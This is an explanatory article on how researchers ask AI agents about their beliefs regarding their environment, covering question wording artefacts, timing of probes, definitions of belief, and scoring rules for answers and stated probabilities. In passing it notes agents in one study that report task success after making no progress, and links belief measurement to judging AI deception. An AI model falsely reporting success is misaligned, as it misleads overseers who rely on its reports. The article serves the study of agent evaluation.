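# Validating Questions That Ask AI Agents What They Believe About Their Environment

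## What a belief probe asks and how its answer is marked

A belief probe is a question an experimenter asks an AI agent to find out what the agent takes to be true of its environment, such as whether a door is open, where a key is, or whether the last command worked. These agents run on large language models, programs trained to continue a text. A developer turns a model into an agent by connecting it to an environment. The model receives an observation, usually as text, and writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a move in a game or a call to a software tool. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result. Observations, actions and results collect in the model's context, the text it reads before writing anything further. The agent has no information beyond this context and what the model learned in training.

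Experimenters ask about beliefs because an action alone rarely shows why an agent failed. Suppose an agent in a simple grid world walks into a wall. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) separates three explanations: the agent is wrong about where it is, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it has the right information but that information does not determine what it does. Each problem needs a different fix. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gives a medical example, in which an agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat further questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer who cannot tell which will not know what to fix. Beliefs also matter for safety because deception means knowingly misleading someone, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language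 Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) notes, so an evaluator who is wrong about what an agent believes will also misjudge whether it is being deceptive.

### From a saved context to a false-belief rate

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, document a complete measurement. Ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs one or three of them keep arguing for the same false answer. After every round the experimenters ask each of the other agents, out of sight of the group, what it thinks the answer is. The procedure has seven steps:

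1. The experimenters fix the context that the agent will read. Here it holds the agent's persona and the last five rounds of discussion, with the agent's own messages labelled as its own.
2. They add the question, for instance who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, and an instruction to answer from the agent's knowledge and from the discussion.
3. They set the answer format: one sentence.
4. The model generates its answer in a separate call, at temperature 0, a setting that makes it pick the likeliest next piece of text at each point. The answer never enters the discussion.
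5. An LLM judge, a second language model that labels the output of the first, reads the sentence and decides whether it gives the true answer, the planted false one, a mixture or neither.
6. That label rests on a comparison with the reference answer, the one the experimenters' key counts as correct (John Wyndham), and with the planted alternative (Muriel Spark).
7. The experimenters add up the labels. Their main figure is the share of agents with the false answer after the last round, and mixed or uncertain answers never count as false.

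Other experiments carry out the same steps differently. For the fifth step, Okcu and colleagues use a parser, a program that turns the generated text into one of the allowed answers. Most of their questions allow only "yes", "no" and "unknown", or the letters standing for them. The parser lower-cases the text, strips quotation marks and final punctuation, and accepts only an exact match, so "yes, there is a wall" would count as invalid. This avoids guessing what a rambling answer meant, but it rejects some intelligible answers. An LLM judge can handle free text, but it adds a second model that makes its own errors.

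The last step, calculating a score, requires a choice about how to count answers that are neither right nor wrong. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) uses five labels: matches the reference, contradicts it, unresolved, abstention, and invalid format. Suppose 100 answers receive these labels 60, 20, 5, 7 and 8 times, respectively. The false-belief rate, the share of answers marked as contradicting the reference, is 20% if all 100 answers are counted and 25% if the experimenter counts only the 80 that clearly match or contradict it. A careless script that treats every non-match as false will report 40%. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which has an agent write down its beliefs as it plays a text game, gives partly correct claims half a point and excludes claims that nobody can verify from the denominator. None of these rules is wrong in itself, but a reader who sees only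 the final percentage cannot tell which one was used.

### The form of the question and the moment of asking

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) appends yes–no questions such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to the interaction history of an agent that acts in a simulated physical space. The answers are easy to mark, but a model may favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question is about. This is called response bias, and the paper's method treats the bias induced by the question as a separate quantity. Adding "unknown" as an option lets the agent express ignorance. Open questions, like the one about the novel, don't suggest an answer, but the judge has to do more work to mark the replies. A third form asks for a probability, as Yamin and colleagues do when they ask a model how likely it is that a patient has a certain condition. An answer of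 0.6 can't be marked true or false for a single patient, so it needs a scoring rule instead of an answer key.

Some experimenters collect an agent's beliefs during the run, before the action that the beliefs concern. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent summarizes the situation and forecasts the outcome in a short structured block immediately before each tool call, and a program later compares the forecast with what happened. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent searching for a hidden object writes one line before each action to list the places where the object could still be.

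The agent gives this kind of report before it acts, so hindsight cannot shape it. But the agent then reads the report as part of its next input. In Sin and colleagues' setup, the history keeps the agent's last belief line and drops its earlier reasoning, so the line carries the belief from one turn to the next. An agent that has to write such lines may well behave differently from one that does not.

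A post-hoc probe comes after the action or the run it is about, and leaves that action as it was. The boundary depends on which action the experimenter has in mind. Huang and colleagues ask their questions between rounds, in the middle of the run, but relative to the message an agent has just posted the probe is post-hoc, and an agent that spoke early in the round has since read what the later speakers wrote. Yamin and colleagues go further and elicit the belief and the action in two separate contexts, so that neither answer can contaminate the other. (Studies of human subjects have found that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next.)

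Separation has its own drawback, because the same model with the same facts can arrive at different beliefs on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. For a given case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which stretch of reasoning the model had just produced. If a claim concerns the agent that acted, the saved context should include the reasoning that led to the action, since without it the model may report a different belief from the one the agent held when it acted.

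Even with a perfect copy of the context, a post-hoc probe starts a new generation. The model rereads everything, now with a question at the end that directs it to one particular fact, and it can work that fact out on the spot. Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which an agent walked into a wall and the model, when asked, correctly reported that the chosen direction was blocked. The map was in the context the whole time, and the question may have been what first made the model check for a wall, so these reports don't show that the agent knew about the wall when it moved. Okcu and colleagues give this warning themselves, so they exclude such reports when they calculate how far actions depart from beliefs.

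Research on introspection in language models has met the same difficulty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model to have registered a fact about its own state before or while reporting it, which excludes cases where the knowledge first appears in the report. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. An agent can correctly answer a question about a wall without introspection, because the question is about its environment. But these requirements apply when the experimenter uses the answer as evidence of what the agent believed when it moved.

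### What "belief" can mean here

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this question, but does have to say which of several measurable things "belief" refers to.

In the most modest sense, an agent's "belief" is the answer it gives from its current context. Huang and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition and concede that wording their question differently could yield somewhat different rates. Under this definition, a probe almost always measures the agent's belief, because the belief is the answer itself, but the results support few conclusions about anything other than the agent's answers.

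In a stronger sense, a belief is a state that guides action. For each case, Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 differently framed questions and decisions, then test whether a single hidden number, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, can account for the responses. If a value inferred from some of the responses predicts the others, "belief" is a useful description of how the model behaves, whether or not the model literally has beliefs. On this view, each answer is a noisy measurement of the hidden number rather than the belief itself. Yamin and colleagues propose two related conditions. The reported belief should be sufficient, meaning that once an observer knows it, the agent's action gives no further information about the true outcome. If it does, the agent had information that it left out of its report. The belief should also be action-guiding, meaning that the agent's choices should shift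 systematically as the belief rises or falls.

The third meaning is an internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to produce its output. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions that one would expect the model to get right, coherent across negations and rephrasings, uniform across subject areas, and actually used when the model generates text.

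The search for such representations relies on activation probes, which share little with belief probes except the name. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact off the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A belief probe works on any model that will answer a question, including one that outsiders can reach only through its maker's interface. An activation probe requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of examples labelled true and false, but it can read the computation that led to the action without asking a new question or generating new text. What it reads is still open to dispute. Okcu and colleagues stress that a fact can be decodable from the activations without playing any part in the agent's choice,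 and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that classifiers trained to detect truth may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead.

### Reliability, validity and three standards of correctness

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the experimenter says it measures. Reliability is easy to overestimate with language models. At temperature 0 a model gives much the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a perfect repetition score shows very little. Okcu and colleagues asked 132 questions about whether a key lay next to the agent in a given direction. The model's most likely answer was right 67.4% of the time, while the most common of ten answers sampled with some randomness was right 97.0% of the time. An experimenter who used only the first method would have recorded about a third of the answers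 as errors, and would have found the same errors when repeating the test.

Reliability therefore does not establish validity. If a model misreads an ambiguous question the same way every time, the false-belief rate will be stable but will still be a product of the question's wording. Validity does require reliability, however, because an answer that changes from one sample to the next cannot be a good measure of any settled belief.

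Validity also depends on what "correct" means, and experiments often conflate three standards. An answer may match the true state of the environment, what the agent could have known from its observations, or what the agent actually believed. The three differ in an example from Sin and colleagues. A red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and not found it, so the evidence leaves cups 2 and 4, each with probability one half. The cylinder is actually under cup 4.

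| The agent's stated belief | Share of named cups that are correct | Judged by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| cup 2 or cup 4 | 1/2 | exact |
| cup 4 | 1 | too narrow |
| cup 2 | 0 | too narrow |
| any of the four | 1/4 | too wide |

If a judge marks answers about what is under the cups by where the object actually is, a lucky guess gets full marks and the only answer that the evidence supports gets half. The opposite problem arises when the environment changes without the agent seeing it. If someone moves a key out of a box after the agent has left the room, "the key is in the box" is false, but it is the answer the agent should give.

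In the notation of Yamin and colleagues, $\theta$ is the true state and $x$ is what the agent has observed. $P^*(\theta \mid x)$ is the probability that the evidence supports, $P_S(\theta \mid x)$ is the agent's subjective probability, and $P_E(\theta \mid x)$ is the probability the agent states when asked. The experimenter sees $P_E$ but not $P_S$, marks $P_E$ against $\theta$ or $P^*$, and usually wants to draw a conclusion about $P_S$.

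The term "belief state" can mislead because, in the literature on decisions under partial information, it means a probability distribution over hidden states given the history of observations, as *Belief Memory* (2026) explains. Computed exactly, this distribution is $P^*$, the belief an ideal reasoner would hold. The agent being tested may or may not share that belief.

The standard an experimenter can apply depends on the environment. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to test beliefs for truth rather than reasonableness, because it is very hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on much of the internet could reasonably believe. A known-state environment, a simulated world that records its true state at every step, removes much of that difficulty. If the experimenter also logs what the agent observed and knows the rules that link observations to hidden states, they can compute $P^*$ as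 well as $\theta$. They can then mark the agent's answers against $P^*$ to test whether it ignored its evidence. The environment does not record $P_S$, however, so to claim that the agent lied about the key, they need some independent sign of what it believed, from its actions, written reasoning or activations.

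## How wording turns a correct answer into a recorded error

An agent answers a question as it reads it, but the experimenter marks the answer according to what they meant to ask. If the two readings have different right answers, an agent with an accurate picture of its environment can be recorded as holding a false belief, even though neither the agent nor the marking program made a mistake. The false-belief rate then includes a wording artefact, which is a result caused by how the experimenter worded the question rather than by what the agent believed.

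### The key and the two boxes

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent in a text game puts a key in a red box. In half of the runs, another character later moves the key to a blue box, and the game shows the agent the move. The experimenter wants to know whether agents keep track of such moves. After each run, they ask "Where did you put the key?" and use the key's final location as the reference answer. The experiment compares two groups of 200 runs each.

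In the arm where the key stays put, 190 of 200 agents answer "red" and are marked correct. In the arm where the key moves, 180 of 200 answer "red", which is also right because that is where they put the key. But the reference answer is "blue", so only the other 20 agents, which didn't answer the question as written, are marked correct. Accuracy is 95% in the first arm and 10% in the second, so the experimenter reports that moving an object lowers agents' accuracy by 85 percentage points.

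The experimenter then returns to the saved contexts and asks, "Which box is the key in at the end of the run?" This time 188 answers are correct in the first arm and 184 in the second.

| Question and marking | Key stays put | Key moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where did you put the key?", marked against the final box | 190 of 200 (95%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 85 points |
| The same answers, marked against the first box | 190 of 200 (95%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 5 points |
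| "Which box is the key in at the end of the run?", marked against the final box | 188 of 200 (94%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 2 points |

The middle row needs no new answers and removes most of the false effect, but it measures whether agents remember their own action, not whether they know where the key is now. An experimenter who finds a fault like this therefore has to ask the agents again, because correcting the reference answers alone can't repair the data.

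### Why the fault looks like a treatment effect

The fault is easy to miss because both arms received the same wording. "Where did you put the key?" is ambiguous in both arms, but in the first arm the key's first and final locations are the same box, so either reading leads to "red". The readings give different answers only when the key moves, and moving the key is the treatment. Experiments on belief are especially prone to this problem because their treatments often separate what is true now from what was true earlier, or what the agent knows from what someone else claims.

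More runs make the problem worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the false effect without correcting it. With 200 runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval is about 80 to 90 points. With 2,000 runs per arm and the same proportions, it is about 83 to 87. The interval measures variation from run to run, so it doesn't account for a misreading that nearly every agent shares. The repaired question gives an interval of about −3 to 7 points, which includes zero.

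A little algebra shows when a fault creates an effect and when it only blurs one. Take a yes–no question that some agents read the opposite way from the experimenter. In arm $a$, let $c_a$ be the share of agents whose belief is right and $f_a$ the chance that the wording reverses the mark. The share of answers marked correct is then

$$m_a = c_a(1-f_a) + (1-c_a)f_a.$$

If the fault is equally common in both arms, so that $f_1 = f_0 = f$, the measured difference is $m_1 - m_0 = (1-2f)(c_1-c_0)$. A fault that reverses 10% of the marks in both arms shrinks a true difference of 20 points to 16 and leaves a true difference of zero unchanged. If the agents are equally accurate in both arms, so that $c_1 = c_0 = c$, but the fault is more common in one arm, the measured difference is $(1-2c)(f_1-f_0)$. With 95% of the agents right in both arms, a fault that reverses 10% of the marks in the treated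 arm alone produces a measured drop of 9 points, although the true difference is zero.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures a case of the milder kind. In that study, language models answer questions about the state of a coding task. Some see only the coding agent's report and others see the full context, and the study measures the gap between the two groups' scores. The researchers paraphrased the reference answers to 300 questions and regraded the same replies. The grade changed for 18.3% of the report-only items and 11.7% of the full-context items, yet the gap moved by only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.024. Any single grade here deserves little weight, but the comparison between the groups still holds.

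Experimenters can also introduce a difference between conditions by wording the questions differently. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), models read logs of experiments on an organism and tried to work out what was wrong with it. One probe named the relevant experiment and trait, gave the result that each candidate fault would predict, and stated how much noise to expect. Another probe gave none of this information. A model that did worse on the second probe might have failed to find the decisive observation, derive the predictions, or allow for noise. The researchers noticed that the probes differed in four ways and added an intermediate one, which supplied the predictions and the noise level but left the model to find the decisive observation in the log. It used the same organisms, transcripts and candidate faults, so a fall in accuracy between neighbouring probes has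 fewer possible explanations.

### Where the two readings come from

In the key example, the time the question refers to is unclear, and the same fault occurs in questions that look harmless. For example, a coding agent runs its tests, sees them fail, fixes the bug and sees them pass. Asked "Did the tests pass?", it reasonably answers "yes" about the latest run, but the experimenter's script took the reference answer, "no", from the first run. Specifying the moment in the question fixes this. Okcu and colleagues do so in their grid-world questions, asking "do you currently have the key?" and, separately, whether the agent will have the key after a given move. They also specify the source of information by starting with "Given the current grid only". Even this careful wording can introduce a new ambiguity, because the prompt gives the agent's key status alongside the grid, and a very literal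 reader might take "grid only" as an instruction to ignore that status.

A model's answer to a question about a past belief can also be affected by what it has read since. If an experimenter asks "What did you think was in the box before you opened it?", the model has already read what was in the box when it answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related objection to a published experiment with a guessing game. The model was supposed to choose a secret value, and at various turns the researchers branched off a copy of the conversation and asked which value it had selected. The answers drifted, and the researchers concluded that the model's belief about the secret was changing. The objection is that the model may never have settled on a secret. In that case, each answer shows which value the model favours when asked, and the answers could shift between turns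 just because the model has read more text. Changing the tense of the question cannot fix this if the model had no earlier belief to report.

A second problem is that a word in the question may refer to more than one thing. If an agent in a room with two doors has just unlocked the north one, it may answer "no" to "Is the door locked?" when the reference answer describes the south door, which leads to the exit. Okcu and colleagues avoid this by asking whether "any door" is open. An indefinite phrase doesn't help, though, if the experimenter has a particular object in mind. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes this question among its misinformation probes for simulated social-media users: "Do you currently believe that a common household item causes serious health issues?" Drain cleaner is a common household item that causes serious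 health issues if swallowed, so an agent that answers "yes" may have accepted a false rumour from the simulation or may just know about drain cleaner. A question that names the item and the alleged illness would distinguish the two cases.

When the context contains someone else's opinion, a question can be ambiguous about whose view it asks for. Suppose a setup guide lists a server's port as 8080, but the agent has seen in the log that the server is running on 9090. "What is the server's port according to your information?" could ask for the port listed in the guide or for the agent's own conclusion. If the reference answer is 9090, an agent that reports 8080 as the documented value will appear to have been misled by the guide, even though it was not.

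Huang and colleagues' experiments with group discussions show that this distinction matters in practice. They first instructed agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, without specifying how much weight to give the discussion. They later wrote one version that asks for "the answer you yourself believe is correct" and another that asks for "the group's position, not your own opinion". In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer while giving the true one as its own. If an experimenter wanted the agents' own views but the agents interpreted the question as asking for the group's position, each of these cases would be wrongly recorded as a false belief. These errors would be more common in groups with persistent liars than in groups without them.

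Even when a question asks for the agent's own view, the answer may reflect a role the agent is playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one playing the role of a believer.

Some questions presuppose a fact. For example, "Why did the upload fail?" presupposes that the upload failed. If it succeeded, a cooperative agent may assume that the questioner knows something it does not, and offer a likely cause such as a lost connection. The experimenter then records that the agent believes the upload failed, although that claim came from the question. It is safer to ask first whether the upload succeeded, and to ask for a cause only if the agent says it didn't.

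*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how readily a model will work with such a premise. An arithmetic problem gave no price for the goods Jones was selling. When the question opened with the irrelevant premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. When the question opened with "Given that" and an invented price of three dollars each, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. That is the right answer if "given that" means "suppose that", so the reply alone doesn't show that the model believed the price. In other items, though, models wrote that the source passage stated the invented premise, which they would not do if they were merely supposing it. To tell supposition from belief, an experimenter has to ask separately what the passage contains.

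Negation causes trouble because English speakers answer negative questions in two ways. If the door stayed shut, the question "Didn't the door open?" might get "no", meaning that it didn't, or "yes", meaning "you're right, it didn't". A parser that accepts only those two words can't determine what the agent meant. The simplest fix is to ask "Did the door open?" A more robust one is to have the agent choose between "the door opened" and "the door did not open". *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models track a character's changing beliefs, does this in the neutral version of its question, where the options state that the belief changed or did not change. The original version offered only "yes" and "no".

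Words such as "working" and "available" have no fixed threshold. If a web server returns an error for one request in five, an agent that needs to fetch one page and can retry will reasonably call it working. But if the experimenter's monitoring script requires an error rate below 1%, the reference answer is "not working". Likewise, a meeting room that is free until three o'clock is available for a short call but not for an afternoon workshop. In both cases the agent knows all the relevant facts, and the disagreement is about the threshold.

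A question can avoid this problem by asking about the specific observation behind the vague word, for example whether the last request returned an error. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, build their probes on such facts, including whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is carrying and whether a rule permits an action. They compute their benchmark's reference answers only from information that the agent has seen. An independent check of the benchmark's content still flagged 98 of roughly 59,000 test records, which Li and colleagues kept and examined in a separate analysis.

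Finally, the list of answers may lack the one the agent needs. An agent that never opened a drawer has to answer "yes" or "no" to "Is the key in the drawer?" It picks "no" because most places don't contain the key. If the key is there, the experimenter records this guess as a false belief. The list may also lack "both". If the agent has copied a file, "Is the file in the project folder or the backup folder?" has no correct single answer, and if the reference answer names one folder, an agent that chooses at random will be marked wrong half the time. The "unknown" option that Okcu and colleagues offer covers cases like the drawer, and their questions about location specify which coordinates to give if an object isn't visible. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) addresses the problem when marking answers. It attaches checkpoints to each question and expects the factual answer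 only if the agent's history passes all of them, meaning the agent had enough opportunity to learn the fact.

An agent may choose an extra option, such as "insufficient information", even when the evidence supports an answer. When *MuSeToM* added that option to its original question, the rate at which models falsely reported a change of belief in tricky cases fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. But the rate at which they correctly reported a change, in cases with a genuine reason for one, fell further, from 76.7% to 59.2%. The option therefore needs a clear instruction about when to use it.

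The same shortage can affect an agent's actions. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents in simulated physical spaces end their tasks by reporting success, and some do so after making no progress. The paper suggests that an agent may have misjudged the state of the task, or may use the report as a default way to end it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so counting every such report as a false belief assumes the first.

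### When loose wording hides a false belief

Wording can also make agents look better than they are. In a variation on the constructed example, suppose that 60 of the 200 agents in the second arm overlook the move and still think the key is in the red box. The experimenter asks "Where did you put the key?" and uses the red box as the reference answer. All 200 agents answer "red", which is correct for that question, so the measured false-belief rate is zero. Asking where the key was at the end of the run would have given a rate of 30%. "Is the key in one of the boxes?" would also miss the error, because "yes" is correct whichever box the agent has in mind. "Now that the key is in the blue box, where will you look for it?" would miss it too, because the question reveals the key's new location.

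Psychologists' classic test of false-belief reasoning can have a subtler version of this problem. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual design for language models. John puts a book in a box, and another character moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The passage stops at a sentence such as "John believes the book is in the", and the researchers check which location the model predicts next. If John was away, the right answer is the box. A model that follows the story will give that answer, but so will one that has lost track of the move and still associates the book with the box.

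*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also asked about the character who moved the object, who must know where it is whether or not anyone else was watching. Yet when the first character had been away, the model Olmo2 13b favoured the old location for the mover too. Its correct answers about the absent character are therefore poor evidence that it had worked out what that character could know. The original question was unambiguous and its reference answer was right, but a confused model and a competent one would both give that answer, so telling them apart required a question they would answer differently.

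### Corrections in the published record

Few such faults have been documented, and there is no well-documented case of researchers withdrawing a finding about an agent's beliefs about its environment because they discovered that the probe was badly worded. This is weak evidence that such faults are rare, since researchers who catch a bad question in a pilot study have no particular reason to publish it.

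The closest case concerns what models report about a user's beliefs. The KaBLE benchmark includes items of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The reference answer is always "yes", because the user has just stated the belief. Models gave that answer much less often when X was false, and earlier researchers took this as a weakness in acknowledging mistaken beliefs. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, propose that the models were often answering whether X is true instead. That reading is plausible, because people rarely ask someone else what they themselves believe, and when they put a claim to an assistant, they usually want to know whether it is right.

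The substitution is visible in some of the models' written reasoning. Given a user's mistaken statement about the First Crusade, one model first said that the question asks whether the statement is true, then listed the historical errors and answered "no". A judge model sorted a sample of 9,000 pieces of reasoning and found fact-checking in 42.9% of them. When the claim was false, answers that involved fact-checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other answers.

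For the repair, Nguyen and Salim left the question alone and added a reminder that "your job is not fact checking" but to answer about the user's stated belief. These are the results for ten models, averaged over the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

| Instruction | Accuracy when X is true | Accuracy when X is false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 86.2% | 48.3% | 37.9 points |
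| With the reminder not to fact-check | 94.5% | 80.7% | 13.8 points |
| With an instruction to fact-check | 84.4% | 37.2% | 47.2 points |

Adding a one-sentence reminder removes nearly two thirds of the original gap. The result also depends on the verb. With "I seriously doubt that X", models did 14.7 points better when X was false, and the reminder reduced that reversed gap to 2.5 points. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, a conference abstract from the same project, covers nine models, reports a rise on false claims from 51% to 88%, and concludes that the weakness may not exist under some phrasings.

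A gap of 13.8 points remains after the correction, so the original finding is weaker but not eliminated. Because "yes" is the right answer to every item, a reminder that only made models more inclined to agree would also raise the scores. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not for the word "yes". For future work, they suggest questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" Items like this, with "no" as the right answer, would help to show whether the reminder does more than make models agree.

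*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment on false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Each agent stated a preference and estimated what percentage of others would agree. The estimates were marked against further samples from the same model, which agree with one another far more than people do. The agents' estimates stayed close to the modest majorities typical of human groups, so they fell short of the actual figure in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Taken at face value, this result shows the opposite of the human bias. Bose noticed the problem with what "others" referred to and calls the result a measurement artefact. He leaves it out of his main findings and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population, but has no corrected figures.

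Other published corrections concern how answers were scored. In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, the first scoring program left 51,670 recorded answers unresolved, and reviewers later classified 50,149 of them. The direction of the effect under study remained uncertain under every version of the scoring.

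## Scoring rules for answers and stated probabilities

Even when a question has only one reading, the experimenter has to choose a scoring rule, the formula that sets how many points each possible answer earns. This choice can change which of two agents looks better informed, and if the agents know the rule, it may also change what they answer.

### Right, wrong and "unknown"

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other. An agent that says "unknown" then scores the same as one that is wrong, so guessing never hurts. To make "unknown" worth saying, an experimenter can charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and "unknown" earns 0. An agent that is right with probability $p$ can expect

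$$p - (1-p)c,$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and with $c = 3$ it is 0.75. An agent that has narrowed a key's location to two equally likely boxes therefore has nothing to gain or lose by guessing when $c = 1$, but should say "unknown" when $c = 3$.

The same rule appears on several scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-\tau$ points for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes $\tau$ the confidence threshold for answering. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1, −1 and 0.4 points for the same outcomes, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that evaluations state the threshold in their instructions. The penalty of 2 it lists for a threshold of 0.75 should be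 3 according to the formula.

The choice of $c$ can reverse the ranking of two agents. In this invented example, agent A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. Agent B answers 60, gets 57 right and says "unknown" to the other 40.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 70 | 57 |
| 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 3 | −20 | 48 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the consequences of an error in the situation the experiment represents. Experimenters should set the penalty before seeing the results and publish the counts of right, wrong and "unknown" answers, so that readers can rescore the results with a different penalty.

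### Scoring a stated probability

If an agent follows the rule with $c = 3$, an answer shows that its confidence is above 0.75 but not how far above. To learn more, the experimenter has to ask for a probability. Let $p$ now be the probability that the agent states for a claim such as "the door is open", and let $o$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Three common penalties are:

- the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$
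- the logarithmic score, $-\ln p$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is false
- the absolute error, $|p-o|$

Suppose the agent's actual belief is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its Brier penalty is 0.09 if the door is open and 0.49 if it is shut, so it expects $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. If it reports 1.0, it expects $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$, so exaggerating costs it something. The absolute error has the opposite effect:

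| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

The result does not depend on the number 0.7. For any belief $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

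The agent cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. The expected absolute error is $q + (1-2q)p$, which falls as $p$ rises whenever $q$ is above one half, so even an agent that is only 51% sure does best by reporting 1.0.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the respondent's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, and the absolute error is not proper. The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but a single answer given 100% that is wrong according to the key makes the average logarithmic score infinite. Experimenters who use the logarithmic score therefore have to cap the penalty, and the cap has a large effect on the result.

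Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scores are also related to the threshold rule. Suppose the rule gives $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and an agent with stated probability $p$ answers at every threshold below $p$. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$ if its answer is right and $-\frac{1}{2}p^2$ if it is wrong. Apart from the constant for being right, this is minus half the Brier score. The Brier score thus summarizes how useful a stated probability would be across the whole range of error penalties, so an experimenter with no particular penalty in mind can use it.

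### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Suppose three agents each judge whether 100 doors are open, and 50 of them are. The first says 0.5 every time. It is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular door, and scores 0.25. The second says 0.6 for every open door and 0.4 for every shut one. It separates them perfectly but is much too cautious, and scores 0.16. The third says 0.9 for 50 doors, of which 45 are open, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are open. It is calibrated and discriminates well, though not perfectly, and scores 0.09.

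To compare what agents know about an environment, it is safer to ask all of them for the probability of the same fixed claim. Many studies instead let a model answer a question and then ask how confident it is in that answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did this with a set of very hard exam questions. GPT-5-nano had a better Brier score than Gemini 3 Flash (0.332 against 0.485), although its answers were much worse. When the researchers discarded each model's least confident answers and averaged its accuracy over every possible cut-off, GPT-5-nano reached 0.178 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.533. GPT-5-nano had the better Brier score because it was less confident in its mostly wrong answers, averaging 0.51 against 0.89. A model that always answered wrongly and always stated a confidence of zero would get a perfect Brier score.

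### Scoring free text

Agents often describe their situation in prose, and if a language model gives the description an overall score, an honest description won't necessarily score highest. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* for peer grading, in which students review one another's homework. They note that made-up comments can get a higher expected score from a language model than honest ones. They build on a method by Wu and Hartline that divides a text into points, which can then be scored with a proper scoring rule.

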